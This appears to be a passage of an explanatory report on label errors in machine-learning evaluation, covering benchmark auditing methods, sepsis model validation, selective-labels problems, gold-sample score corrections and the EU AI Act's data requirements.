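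They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same form as kappa but allows for many interchangeable raters. They also ran a pilot on 100 random items from each set with more experienced workers, and compared two majority votes from that group.

| Test set | Agreement between the two votes | Expected by chance | Alpha | Alpha with experienced workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20news | 76.3% | 74.2% | 0.08 | 0.31 |
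| Amazon Reviews | 64.8% | 62.0% | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| IMDB | 59.0% | 55.9% | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 71.7% | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| QuickDraw | 76.7% | 61.9% | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.9% | 64.8% | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| MNIST | 86.0% | 70.4% | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Caltech-256 | 87.2% | 69.3% | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet | 71.8% | 50.2% | 0.44 | 0.44 |

For the three text datasets, alpha was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two votes gave the same verdict on 59 to 76% of the items, but chance alone would have produced 56 to 74%. This casts doubt on the corrections for those datasets, and probably on the estimated error rates too, since a total of near-random verdicts is weak evidence about the labels.

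The workers saw only flagged items, which are likely to be the hardest in each set, so the result does not mean that the original labels were random. The replication was also imperfect, because workers in the original study saw some unpublished example items, and Wong and colleagues showed theirs none. This may explain why individual workers agreed much less on ImageNet in the replication (0.22 against 0.47).

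Experienced workers did better on every dataset, and four of the nine reached 0.6. Some of the improvement may come from comparing two runs by the same team with the same template, and 100 items is a small sample. Still, the jump on Amazon Reviews from 0.07 to 0.64 is hard to explain without better raters. Taking the majority of five votes had done little for the text datasets, because combining near-random votes gives a near-random result.

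### Confident learning

Northcutt and colleagues chose which labels to review with confident learning. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, set out the procedure. For the hospital's X-rays it would go like this:

1. Divide the X-rays into parts, and predict each part with a model trained on the others. Every X-ray now has a predicted probability from a model that never saw its label.
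2. Find the average confidence for each class. Suppose X-rays labelled "pneumonia" get an average pneumonia probability of 0.7, and those labelled "none" get an average probability of 0.9 for "none". These averages become the thresholds.
3. Give each X-ray a "confident" label if its probability for some class passes that class's threshold. If it passes more than one, take the most probable.
4. Count how often each recorded label goes with each confident label. If 250 of the 300 X-rays labelled "pneumonia" have a confident label and it is "none" for 25 of them, the estimate is that 10% of the 300, or 30 labels, are wrong.
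5. Flag the most suspicious X-rays. One version flags every conflict between the recorded and confident labels, and another takes the 30 X-rays labelled "pneumonia" that have the lowest pneumonia probability.

An X-ray labelled "pneumonia" might have a pneumonia probability of only 0.04. Its probability for "none" is then 0.96, which is above the threshold of 0.9, so the procedure flags it as a conflict. An X-ray with a pneumonia probability of 0.4 passes neither threshold and gets no confident label. Pickler and colleagues include a simpler baseline that ignores the thresholds and flags every X-ray whose prediction differs from its label.

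Separate thresholds for each class help when the model is less confident about one class than another. But the method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, so every patient without pneumonia is equally likely to be mislabelled. A keyword rule that mislabels heart-failure patients and hardly anyone else violates that assumption.

Flagging often cut the number of items that people had to review by up to 90% in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, but it also missed many problem labels. Experts who reviewed a sample of ImageNet images found a problem with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Only about 11% of the images were flagged, so these rates imply that flagging caught roughly a quarter of the problem labels. The share rises to about 40% if we count only labels with a single clear replacement.

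### Flagging items that stronger models get wrong

When many models have answered the same questions, the pattern of their answers can reveal errors in the answer key. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, describes how the chance of answering each question correctly rises with ability. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied it to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks totaling 20,986 items. Four of the benchmarks involve choosing the best of several responses, and three consist of factual multiple-choice questions.

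For a model with ability $\theta$, the probability of matching the key on a given item is

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The number $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. Very weak models match the key with probability $c$, and very strong ones with probability $d$.

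On a sound item, $d$ should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models become less likely to match it, and $d$ falls towards 0. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$, and flagged it if $d = 0$ explained the answers better. They flagged 874 items, including one whose recorded "best" answer claimed that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

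Of the flagged items, 81% were either mislabelled or so subjective that no single answer was best, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled. Counting how many models disagreed with the answer key did worse, at 73.5%, so knowing which models are strong helps.

The judge in this evaluation was another language model, GPT-5.4, which read arguments from models on both sides. Having people review some 20,000 items would have been impractical, but a strong model is likely to agree with other strong models. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models left the ranking almost unchanged. This rules out one kind of circularity, but all the models could still share a bias.

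The method probably missed many faulty items even by this judge's standard. Three per cent of the roughly 18,000 unflagged items is about 550, compared with about 700 faulty items among the flagged ones, so the method found a little over half of the faulty items. It also can't assess an item that every model answers the same way. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 such items before fitting. On most of them, all the models agreed with the key, but they would also agree with a wrong key if they had all learned the same mistake.

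The method can also flag sound items. It flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. Weaker models seemed to guess on these questions, while stronger ones chose the same tempting wrong answer. A wrong answer key produces the same pattern, so Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason to review an item rather than relabel it.

Flagged items can also help identify models that have learned a benchmark's errors. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (a model that scores responses for use in training), agreed with 78% of the labels that the method flagged as wrong, while its peers agreed with about 38%. These figures are the reproduction rate from earlier, measured on suspected errors. The model may have seen the test labels in training, its developers may have tuned it too closely to public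 benchmarks, or it may share the labellers' habits for some other reason. Nobody outside the company can tell which without the training data.

### When most flags are false alarms

Automatic flags are not always this reliable. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks and flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the answer key. An automated checker that could search for evidence then examined 998 of these. It confirmed that the key was wrong for 238 (23.8%) and classified 653 (65.4%) as false alarms. The remaining 107 were in neither group.

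The 23.8% is the share of checked flags that were right, not the share of all answers that are wrong. Changing every flagged answer to the models' majority answer would probably introduce more errors than it fixed.

Several differences could explain why this audit had so many more false alarms than Land and Bikel's. It gave weak models the same vote as strong ones, and three of the ten had only 8 billion parameters. It also used far fewer models. When Land and Bikel cut their panel from 114 models to 7, the share of real errors among the top 100 items fell from 98% to 71%. The subject may also matter, because the right answer to a cybersecurity question can change when an official database does. The two audits also used different checkers, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

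Berriche and colleagues did not check the unflagged questions, so their audit can't show how many wrong answer keys the majority of models had accepted. In *AQuA*, a 2023 comparison of detection methods, Goswami, Sanil and colleagues point out that this limit applies generally to studies in which experts see only flagged items.

### The blind spot of automatic flagging

If the hospital flags every test X-ray on which its model disagrees with the label, it catches 95% of the wrong labels with Model A and 5% with Model B. For two classes, the share caught is always $1 - r$, where $r$ is the reproduction rate, so flagging works worst for the models whose held-out scores are most inflated.

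The number of flags is misleading in the same way. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, give a formula for it:

$$\text{share flagged} = \rho \times \frac{\text{share of wrong labels found}}{\text{share of flags that are right}}.$$

With Model A, 12.2% of the X-rays are flagged, fairly close to the true error rate of 10%. With Model B, only 3.2% are flagged, and most of those flags are false alarms. A hospital that used Model B could easily conclude that its labels contained few errors.

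Flags from a different model can help. If reviewers checked the test labels that Model A disagreed with, corrected the wrong ones, and then scored Model B on the corrected test set, Model B would get about 88%, close to its true accuracy. This assumes the two models repeat errors independently. But the hospital would need a model that hadn't learned the labelling rule, and it is unlikely to get one by training on the same labels.

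A model can repeat wrong labels for two reasons. The one that is easy to deal with is that it has memorised individual labels. Li and colleagues trained image models until they reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels in their training data, many of them isolated human mistakes. Comparing the models' predictions with the labels then found between 0 and 1% of the errors. Confident learning avoids most of this problem because each prediction comes from a model that was not trained on the label being checked. On a set of photographs where human annotators had got 39.4% of the labels wrong, it flagged 34.3% of the labels, and nearly all of those flags were right.

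The other reason is that the model has learned a pattern in the errors, as Model B did. Holding out the label doesn't help, because the model can learn the same pattern from the other examples. Pickler and colleagues measured how much this matters by adding errors to two sets of small photographs. In one version they changed 20% of the labels to a random other class, and in the other they changed 20% to one particular class, so that the errors followed a pattern. They also tested three datasets with naturally occurring errors, one with two different sets of labels.

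The table shows the share of wrong labels that each method missed when reviewers could check only as many items as there were errors. The disagreement method is the simple version of confident learning. The averaging method, which Pickler and colleagues found the most consistent, averages a model's predictions throughout training and compares the recorded label's score with that of the highest-scoring other label.

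| Labels | Missed by flagging disagreements | Missed by averaging over training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 9% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, errors towards one class | 33% | 6% |
| CIFAR-100, random errors | 14% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, errors towards one class | 63% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst human labels | 17% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10N, combined human labels | 30% | 23% |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 33% | 28% |
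| Food-101N, real errors | 44% | 35% |

The disagreement method was three to five times as likely to miss errors with a direction. Averaging helped a lot with these artificial errors, probably because a model tends to learn the common, correct labels before it memorises the exceptions. It helped less with real errors, and even the better method missed 13% to 35% of them.

The results for artificial errors probably understate the problem, because the correct label remained the majority in every class, as in Khan and Misri's experiments.

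Li and colleagues saw an even larger effect when they moved labels to a similar class, such as from truck to car. When 60% of CIFAR-100 labels were randomly wrong, confident learning ranked a wrong label, picked at random, as more suspicious than a randomly picked correct one 97% of the time. When 40% of the labels had been moved to a similar class, that figure fell to 69%, and 44% of the labels it flagged were correct.

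Their own method did better on the same test, scoring 94%. For each example, it calculates how the model's internal numbers would change if training continued on that example, then compares those changes with the average for each class. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", the changes don't match the average for dogs, and relabeling the photograph "cat" gives a better match. The method works even after the model has learned to answer "dog" for that photograph.

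The same method, however, found 72% of the human labeling errors in one dataset and 45% in another. In the second dataset, it found 28% of the confusions between closely related classes, such as two kinds of tree, and 54% of the other errors. Part of its success may also come from the models' earlier training on ImageNet rather than from the labels in these datasets.

Results differ on which method is best. Goswami and colleagues tested four methods on 17 datasets of images, text, tables and time series, and confident learning came last. Li and colleagues found that it performed about as well overall as their new method. Goswami and colleagues did little tuning, which may explain some of the difference. They also found that errors that depended on the true class or the input were much harder to detect than uniformly random ones.

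A better algorithm cannot remove the blind spot completely. In the earlier example, two hospitals had identical files, but only one had correct labels. Any method that uses only the file will flag the same X-rays at both hospitals, so it cannot be right about the disputed ones at both. Language models can find mistakes in answer keys because they use information from outside the dataset, and pretrained image models do the same to a smaller extent.

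The hospital can still test for the blind spot by also relabelling a random sample of the unflagged X-rays. With Model B, 190 of the 1,936 unflagged labels are wrong, so a sample of 200 should contain about 20 errors. Relabelling the sample would show that the flags had missed most of the errors, provided the reviewers can tell heart failure from pneumonia. Reviewers who follow the keyword rule would find almost nothing wrong.

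## Checks from outside the labelling process

If the labels, the model and the reviewers all share an error, the hospital can find it only with a check whose mistakes have a different cause. The check doesn't have to be more accurate than the labels. Suppose the keyword rule has mislabelled 200 of the 2,000 test X-rays. A second program that copies the rule's mistakes and makes no others would be right about 90% of the patients, but it would not contradict a single wrong label. A blood test that is wrong about a random 20% of patients would contradict about 160 of the 200 wrong labels. It would also contradict about 360 correct ones, so one disagreement would be only weak evidence of a wrong label. But the test would contradict about 80% of the labels for the mislabelled heart-failure patients and only 20% for everyone else, a pattern that would be hard to miss.

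### A second outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues compared a model's predicted-cost scores with patients' chronic conditions, an outcome measured separately from the cost labels. Researchers can also train a model on the separate outcome, as one team did in 2021 with knee pain.

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which British researchers developed decades ago by studying white patients. In American data on 4,172 people with the disease or at high risk of it, Black patients' pain scores were worse than other patients' by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Among people with the same grade, the difference was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of the gap. Either most of the extra pain had causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the knees had damage that the grade does not measure.

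A held-out test against radiologists' grades could not settle this, because a network that reproduced every grade would miss any damage the radiologists missed. The team instead trained a network on 25,049 knee X-rays, using each patient's own pain score as the label. In 1,295 other patients, the gap between people with the same predicted pain was 6.1 points, so the predictions accounted for 43% of the original gap.

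Pain scores also have errors, since they depend on mood and on how people answer questionnaires. But the network's only input was the X-rays, so it could learn only what was visible in them. It might still have recognised patients' race from the image and learned that Black patients report more pain. The team trained another version without any Black patients, so that it could not learn that link. This version still explained about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Versions trained on equally large mixed groups explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. Recognising race could account for part of that difference, or the network may have needed examples of kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients.

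The predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade, and the team couldn't identify which features of the knee the network used. The result is good evidence that the grade leaves something out, but much weaker evidence for using the network's score to choose patients for surgery, because nobody tested whether the operations would help the patients chosen that way.

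### Testing elsewhere with a different label

Testing a model at a second hospital can expose a label problem if that hospital also defines the label differently. The best-known case involves sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many American hospitals, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its first sepsis prediction model. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, according to IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. (IHPI is the university's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation.)

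Singh attributed the difference to Epic's labels. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The hospital, the definition of sepsis and the timing all changed at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the label. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, isolated the timing by keeping one hospital and one definition and varying only which of the model's predictions counted.

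| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Timing alone therefore moved the AUC by more than the whole gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Epic's first model used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent foresight probably came from the doctors' own suspicions. A held-out test would reward this if the labels also depended on when doctors acted. (Some of the drop must also come from the model having less data earlier in the stay.)

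The model's performance also varies between hospitals. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that external evaluations have given AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The billing codes are a plausible cause of the gap, but the evidence for timing is stronger. To separate the two, researchers would need to score the same predictions from one hospital against both billing codes and clinical criteria.

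Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, using one clinical definition of sepsis. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so differences between hospitals could also account for most or all of the original gap. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The second version still scored 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before doctors seemed to suspect sepsis.

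Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this definition also misses some cases. A patient counts as having a suspected infection only after a doctor orders a culture and gives antibiotics, so the labels leave out any case that no doctor suspected, as with the untested patients described earlier. Billing codes would probably miss the same cases.

The model's alerts may also affect the labels. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. This effect was probably small, because Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the hospitals introduced the new model, and the hospitals already had alerts from the old one. Physicians could provide a more independent check by reviewing a random sample of records, including those of patients who never had a culture.

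### Cases whose outcome nobody recorded

When labels are wrong because some patients were never tested, the most direct remedy is to test a random sample of patients. In the earlier example, 20% of the patients in each of two groups had an infection, but the labels showed 18% and 10% because doctors tested the second group less. If the hospital tested 400 random patients from each group, whatever their doctors thought, it would find an infection rate of 20% in both, give or take 4 points. It could also evaluate the model on those 800 patients.

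A random blood test is easy to justify, but a random biopsy usually isn't, and a court can't release defendants at random to see who comes back. Researchers can instead use the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues call their version of this "contraction" in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). With made-up numbers, it works like this:

1. A lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 fail to return to court. A stricter judge hears 1,000 similar cases and releases 800, of whom 140 fail to return.
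2. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk. The court already knows what each of them did.
3. The researchers remove the 100 with the highest predicted risk, which leaves 800, the same number that the stricter judge released.
4. If 60 of those 100 had failed to return, 120 failures remain. The algorithm has done better than the stricter judge, who had 140.

This comparison avoids guessing what the 100 defendants jailed by the lenient judge would have done if released. But it works only if the two judges receive similar cases, and the result covers only policies that jail everyone the lenient judge jailed, plus others.

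Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the same idea in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), with data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City, where the judge who hears a case depends largely on who is working that day. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants and reduced failures to appear in court by 18.7%. If they had jailed the additional defendants in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points.

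Kleinberg and colleagues also estimate that an algorithm could reduce failures to appear by about 25% without jailing more people. That figure is less certain because it involves releasing people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate how these people would have behaved from similar defendants whom judges had released, and the judges may have known something that was not in the file. However, a model trained to imitate the judges from the file alone made better decisions than the judges did, which suggests that whatever else they responded to was mostly misleading.

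Comparing judges addresses missing outcomes, but it cannot reveal that a proxy is biased in every judge's cases. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, and courts record that for everyone they release. If the outcome were re-arrest instead, the police would influence the labels in every judge's cases.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another approach, which fills in a missing outcome as negative when several decision-makers consistently reject similar cases. This relies on their consensus being right. If every doctor in a hospital overlooks the same illness in the same kind of patient, the method turns their mistake into a label.

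When decision-makers know things that the data leave out, researchers can often estimate only a range for an algorithm's performance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a single estimate only under stronger assumptions, including that the recorded information accounts for which outcomes are missing. D'Amour (2025) gives a lending example in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. If loan officers refuse 100 of 1,000 applicants whom an algorithm would accept, anywhere from 0 to 100 of those refused might have defaulted, so the algorithm's total default count could vary by up to 100.

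D’Amour explains a recent result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows this range by combining two groups of officers with different approval habits. The same work shows that a randomised trial can measure exactly how much AI advice changes officers' error rates, even though nobody sees whether refused applicants would have repaid. Random assignment gives officers with and without the advice about the same share of applicants who would repay. If the officers with the advice approve more of these applicants, they must wrongly refuse correspondingly fewer.

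### Correcting a score with a gold sample

A **gold sample** is a small random set of items that a reference standard, such as an expert panel, relabels. The hospital could score its model on those items alone and ignore the more plentiful ordinary labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use both. Their method takes the score on the ordinary labels and subtracts an estimate of its error, which comes from the gold sample. It is closely related to the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have long used.

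Let $g_i$ be 1 if the model matches the recorded label on item $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if it matches the gold label. With $N$ ordinary items and $n$ gold items that have both labels,

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(g_j - z_j\right).$$

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 X-rays with ordinary labels and another 500, chosen at random from the same source, that an expert panel has also labelled. Model B, which has learned the labelling rule, scores 96.8% on the ordinary labels. In the 500, we would expect it to repeat a wrong label on about 47 or 48 X-rays and to give the right answer despite a wrong label on 2 or 3. The ordinary labels therefore overstate its accuracy by about 45 in 500, or 9 points, and the corrected accuracy is 87.8%.

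The margin of error has one part from each set. The difference $g - z$ has a variance of 0.0919, and $g$ has a variance of 0.0310, so the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0919}{500} + \frac{0.0310}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.027.$$

The margin is about 2.7 points. The gold sample alone would also give 87.8% on average, with a margin of about 2.9 points, so the 10,000 ordinary labels add very little. If only 1% of those labels were wrong and the model had similar accuracy, they would help much more, reducing the margin to about 1.1 points.

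For Model A, which rarely repeats wrong labels, the basic method is worse than using the gold sample alone. Its margin is also about 2.7 points, while the gold sample alone would give about 1.5. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) avoids this by choosing a weight, $\lambda$, for the ordinary labels. The method ignores them when $\lambda = 0$ and becomes the basic version when $\lambda = 1$. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed weight gives an unbiased estimate, however biased the ordinary labels are. The best weight here is about 0.7 for Model B, which gives a margin of about 2.6 points, and about 0.2 for Model A, which gives about 1.4.

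The guarantee holds only if the gold items are a random sample and the predictions come from a model that wasn't trained on the same data, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out. The gold labels must also be correct. If the panel that assigned them followed the keyword rule, Model B's score would stay at about 96.8%.

Developers of language models have a similar problem when they use one model as a "judge" to mark another's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the result with the judge's sensitivity $q_1$ (the share of good answers it passes) and specificity $q_0$ (the share of bad answers it fails), which researchers estimate from a small set of human labels. If the judge passes a share $p$ of all answers, the share that are really good is

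$$\frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}.$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70% passes 75% of answers, an estimated 69% are good. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) includes the uncertainty in the judge's two error rates in the final statistical test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also lets the rates differ between kinds of answer, because a judge may be more lenient towards some kinds than others.

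These corrections move the score towards the human labels, including any bad habits of the people who wrote them. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a method that stops a judge from favouring long answers. The method helped when the human reference did not favour length, but made the rankings worse on two datasets where the reference did. In one, people had scored summaries, and the longer summaries may have been better. In the other, GPT-4 had ranked the answers, and GPT-4 rewards detail. Comparing the judge with GPT-4's rankings can't show whether length made the answers better or both models just preferred longer ones.

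### When the reference standard is imperfect

Expert panels make mistakes too, and any mistakes that the model shares still inflate the corrected score.

In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published a way to estimate the accuracy of two tests when nobody knows the truth. It needs two groups of patients in which the illness is not equally common. Suppose the hospital uses an X-ray reading and a blood test to look for pneumonia in its emergency department and at an outpatient clinic, with these results:

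| Result | Emergency department | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 29.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the X-ray positive | 12.6% | 9.9% |
| Only the blood test positive | 8.6% | 8.9% |
| Both negative | 49.4% | 73.1% |

Each column adds up to 100%, so the two columns contain three independent numbers each, or six in total. There are also six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the share of patients with pneumonia in each place. Here the solution is a sensitivity of 90% for the X-ray and 80% for the blood test, a specificity of 90% for both, and pneumonia rates of 40% and 10%. A mirror-image solution also fits, but it would make both tests worse than guessing.

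The method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both places, which may not be true if emergency patients are sicker. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it also assumes that mistakes are independent. The second assumption is reasonable for an X-ray and a blood test, but much less so for a radiologist and a model given the same X-ray.

Suppose the radiologist and the model are both detecting a certain kind of shadow, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. The shadow appears in 85% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it. The method will estimate that both are 95% sensitive and 95% specific for pneumonia, when the true figures are 81.5% and 77%. It will also estimate the pneumonia rates as 46% and 26.5%, when they are 40% and 10%. Because the method has six unknowns to fit six numbers, it can fit them perfectly, and the results give the hospital no sign that the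 mistakes are correlated.

With a third test, the hospital has more numbers than unknowns, so it can check whether the assumptions fit the results. But a third reading of the same X-ray would probably show the same shadow and appear to confirm the first two. A test based on something else, such as a lung culture, would be more useful even if it were less accurate.

### How large an error would change the conclusion

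Sometimes no independent measure exists, as with most crimes that the police never learn about. Researchers can then use sensitivity analysis to work out how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn a finding.

Suppose a model finds 80 of 100 recorded infections in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. If doctors and the model had both missed another 15 infections in the second group, the model would have found only 80 of 115 there, or 70%. Fifteen wrong labels among 2,000, or 0.75%, would be enough to hide a 10-point gap between the groups. The hospital can consider whether 15 missed infections are plausible, given how often its doctors test each group.

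*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) provides software for more complicated cases. The user specifies how the recorded label might differ from the target and sets a maximum share of wrong labels. The software then calculates the best and worst values of a fairness measure that are consistent with the data.

Fawkes and colleagues applied this to 14 datasets commonly used to study fairness, and found that even small errors could make many of the results uninformative. For one model trained on the Adult census data, they allowed up to 5% wrong labels and up to 5% of people missing from the data. The worst possible unfairness then reached the highest value the measure can take.

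The measure that compares only each group's share of positive predictions was the most robust, and measures of whether positive predictions are equally reliable across groups were the least robust.

These are worst cases, in which the wrong labels fall wherever they do the most damage. Real errors are probably less damaging, and adding assumptions narrows the range. For data on reoffending, for example, an analyst might assume that everyone recorded as reoffending really did, so the only errors are undetected crimes. Fawkes and colleagues also tried assuming that, within each group, detection doesn't depend on anything else about the person. This let them calculate one of the error rates exactly. But police catch people more often in some neighbourhoods than in others, so the exact answer could easily be wrong. Fawkes and colleagues sensibly recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible,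 to see which ones the result depends on.

The same reasoning works for missing outcomes, where the analyst assumes a limit on how much unobserved cases differ from similar observed ones. When Kleinberg and colleagues took a similar approach to jailed defendants, their results changed little even under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges could see.

### Cost and delay

Finding that a score is wrong takes much less work than measuring the true score precisely. With 100 gold labels, the hospital could estimate the 9-point error in Model B's score to within about 6 points, so it would probably notice the problem. Those labels would take 10 hours of work if three radiologists each spent two minutes on every X-ray. To estimate Model B's true accuracy to within 1 point, the hospital would need about 4,100 gold labels, which would take more than 400 hours.

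The 10,000 ordinary labels would reduce the number of gold labels needed only to about 3,600. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that cheap labels reduce this number by about $R^2$, the share of the variation in the gold results that the cheap ones explain. For Model B, $R^2$ is 16%. A team can estimate $R^2$ from a small pilot before paying for the rest of the labels.

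An expert panel can finish within weeks, but it may share the original radiologists' habits. Evidence from outside the X-ray, such as a later culture or the patient's response to treatment, is often more independent but takes longer to arrive. It is also harder to interpret if doctors have acted on the model's prediction in the meantime. The wait is short for a model that predicts sepsis within hours, but if a model predicts reoffending over two years, its developers may have replaced it before the results are in.

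Evaluations in other hospitals are even slower because they require agreements, data and staff at each site. Epic released its second sepsis model in 2022, and the study of four health systems appeared in February 2026. Epic reported that by August 2025, 731 hospitals were already using the second model and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

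## Who is required to check labels, and what buyers and regulators can ask for

A hospital could use about ten hours of expert time to find out that Model B's score is inflated, but as of December 2026, few laws require a developer to do such a check. The most detailed legal requirement on labels is Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which does not apply yet.

### What Article 10 asks for

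The AI Act sets its main requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products. *Article 10*, as published by the European Commission, requires the data for training, validating and testing these systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". *Recital 67*, an introductory paragraph of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes clear that this requirement covers data sets "including the labels".

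Article 10 also requires developers to manage how they prepare the data, including annotation and labelling. They must state their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". They must also examine the data for biases that could endanger health, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures against any they find.

A developer who reported only held-out accuracy would almost certainly not comply with Article 10, but it is unclear how much more a developer has to do. The article sets no maximum label error rate. It doesn't require anyone to relabel a sample, or require the test labels to come from a different process than the training labels. The makers of the hospital's X-ray model could describe their keyword program accurately, show that its labels match the radiologists' reports, and report equal accuracy for men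 and women, and the heart-failure patients would still have the wrong label. A regulator could argue that the developers had not removed errors "to the best extent possible", but would first need evidence that the errors existed.

Article 10 also lets developers meet the quality requirements through a combination of data sets instead of in each one. This is reasonable for coverage, since one hospital's patients can fill gaps in another's data, but riskier for label errors, because pooling can hide them, as it hid the ethnic differences in automatic tumour outlines.

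Article 10 does not mention proxy labels, though its requirement to state what the data are supposed to measure comes close. The developers of the cost algorithm would have had to write down that they were using cost to represent medical need, and a reviewer might then have asked for evidence. But the article does not explicitly require developers to test that assumption, and a bias examination that looked only at costs would have found little. A regulator could still argue that accurate bills are not "relevant" labels for a system meant to find sick people, but no court has ruled on that argument.

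Developers must also keep a technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, as originally adopted, lists what the file must contain, including the labelling procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the accuracy for particular groups of people, and an explanation of why the performance measures are appropriate. The file must also state the system's intended purpose and what its designers built it to optimise. For the cost algorithm, those two entries would have read something like "find patients with complex health needs" and "predict next year's cost", which would have put the mismatch in writing. But the file is for regulators and the bodies that assess products, and a hospital buying the software would normally see it only if the contract gave it access.

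### Late dates and unfinished standards

In July 2026 the EU postponed these requirements. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the stand-alone uses. The later date would probably apply to the X-ray model, because EU law treats most diagnostic software as a medical device.

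*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amends the Act, cites late technical standards as one reason for a heavier compliance burden than expected. It also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection, so Article 10 may not apply in full to every medical device.

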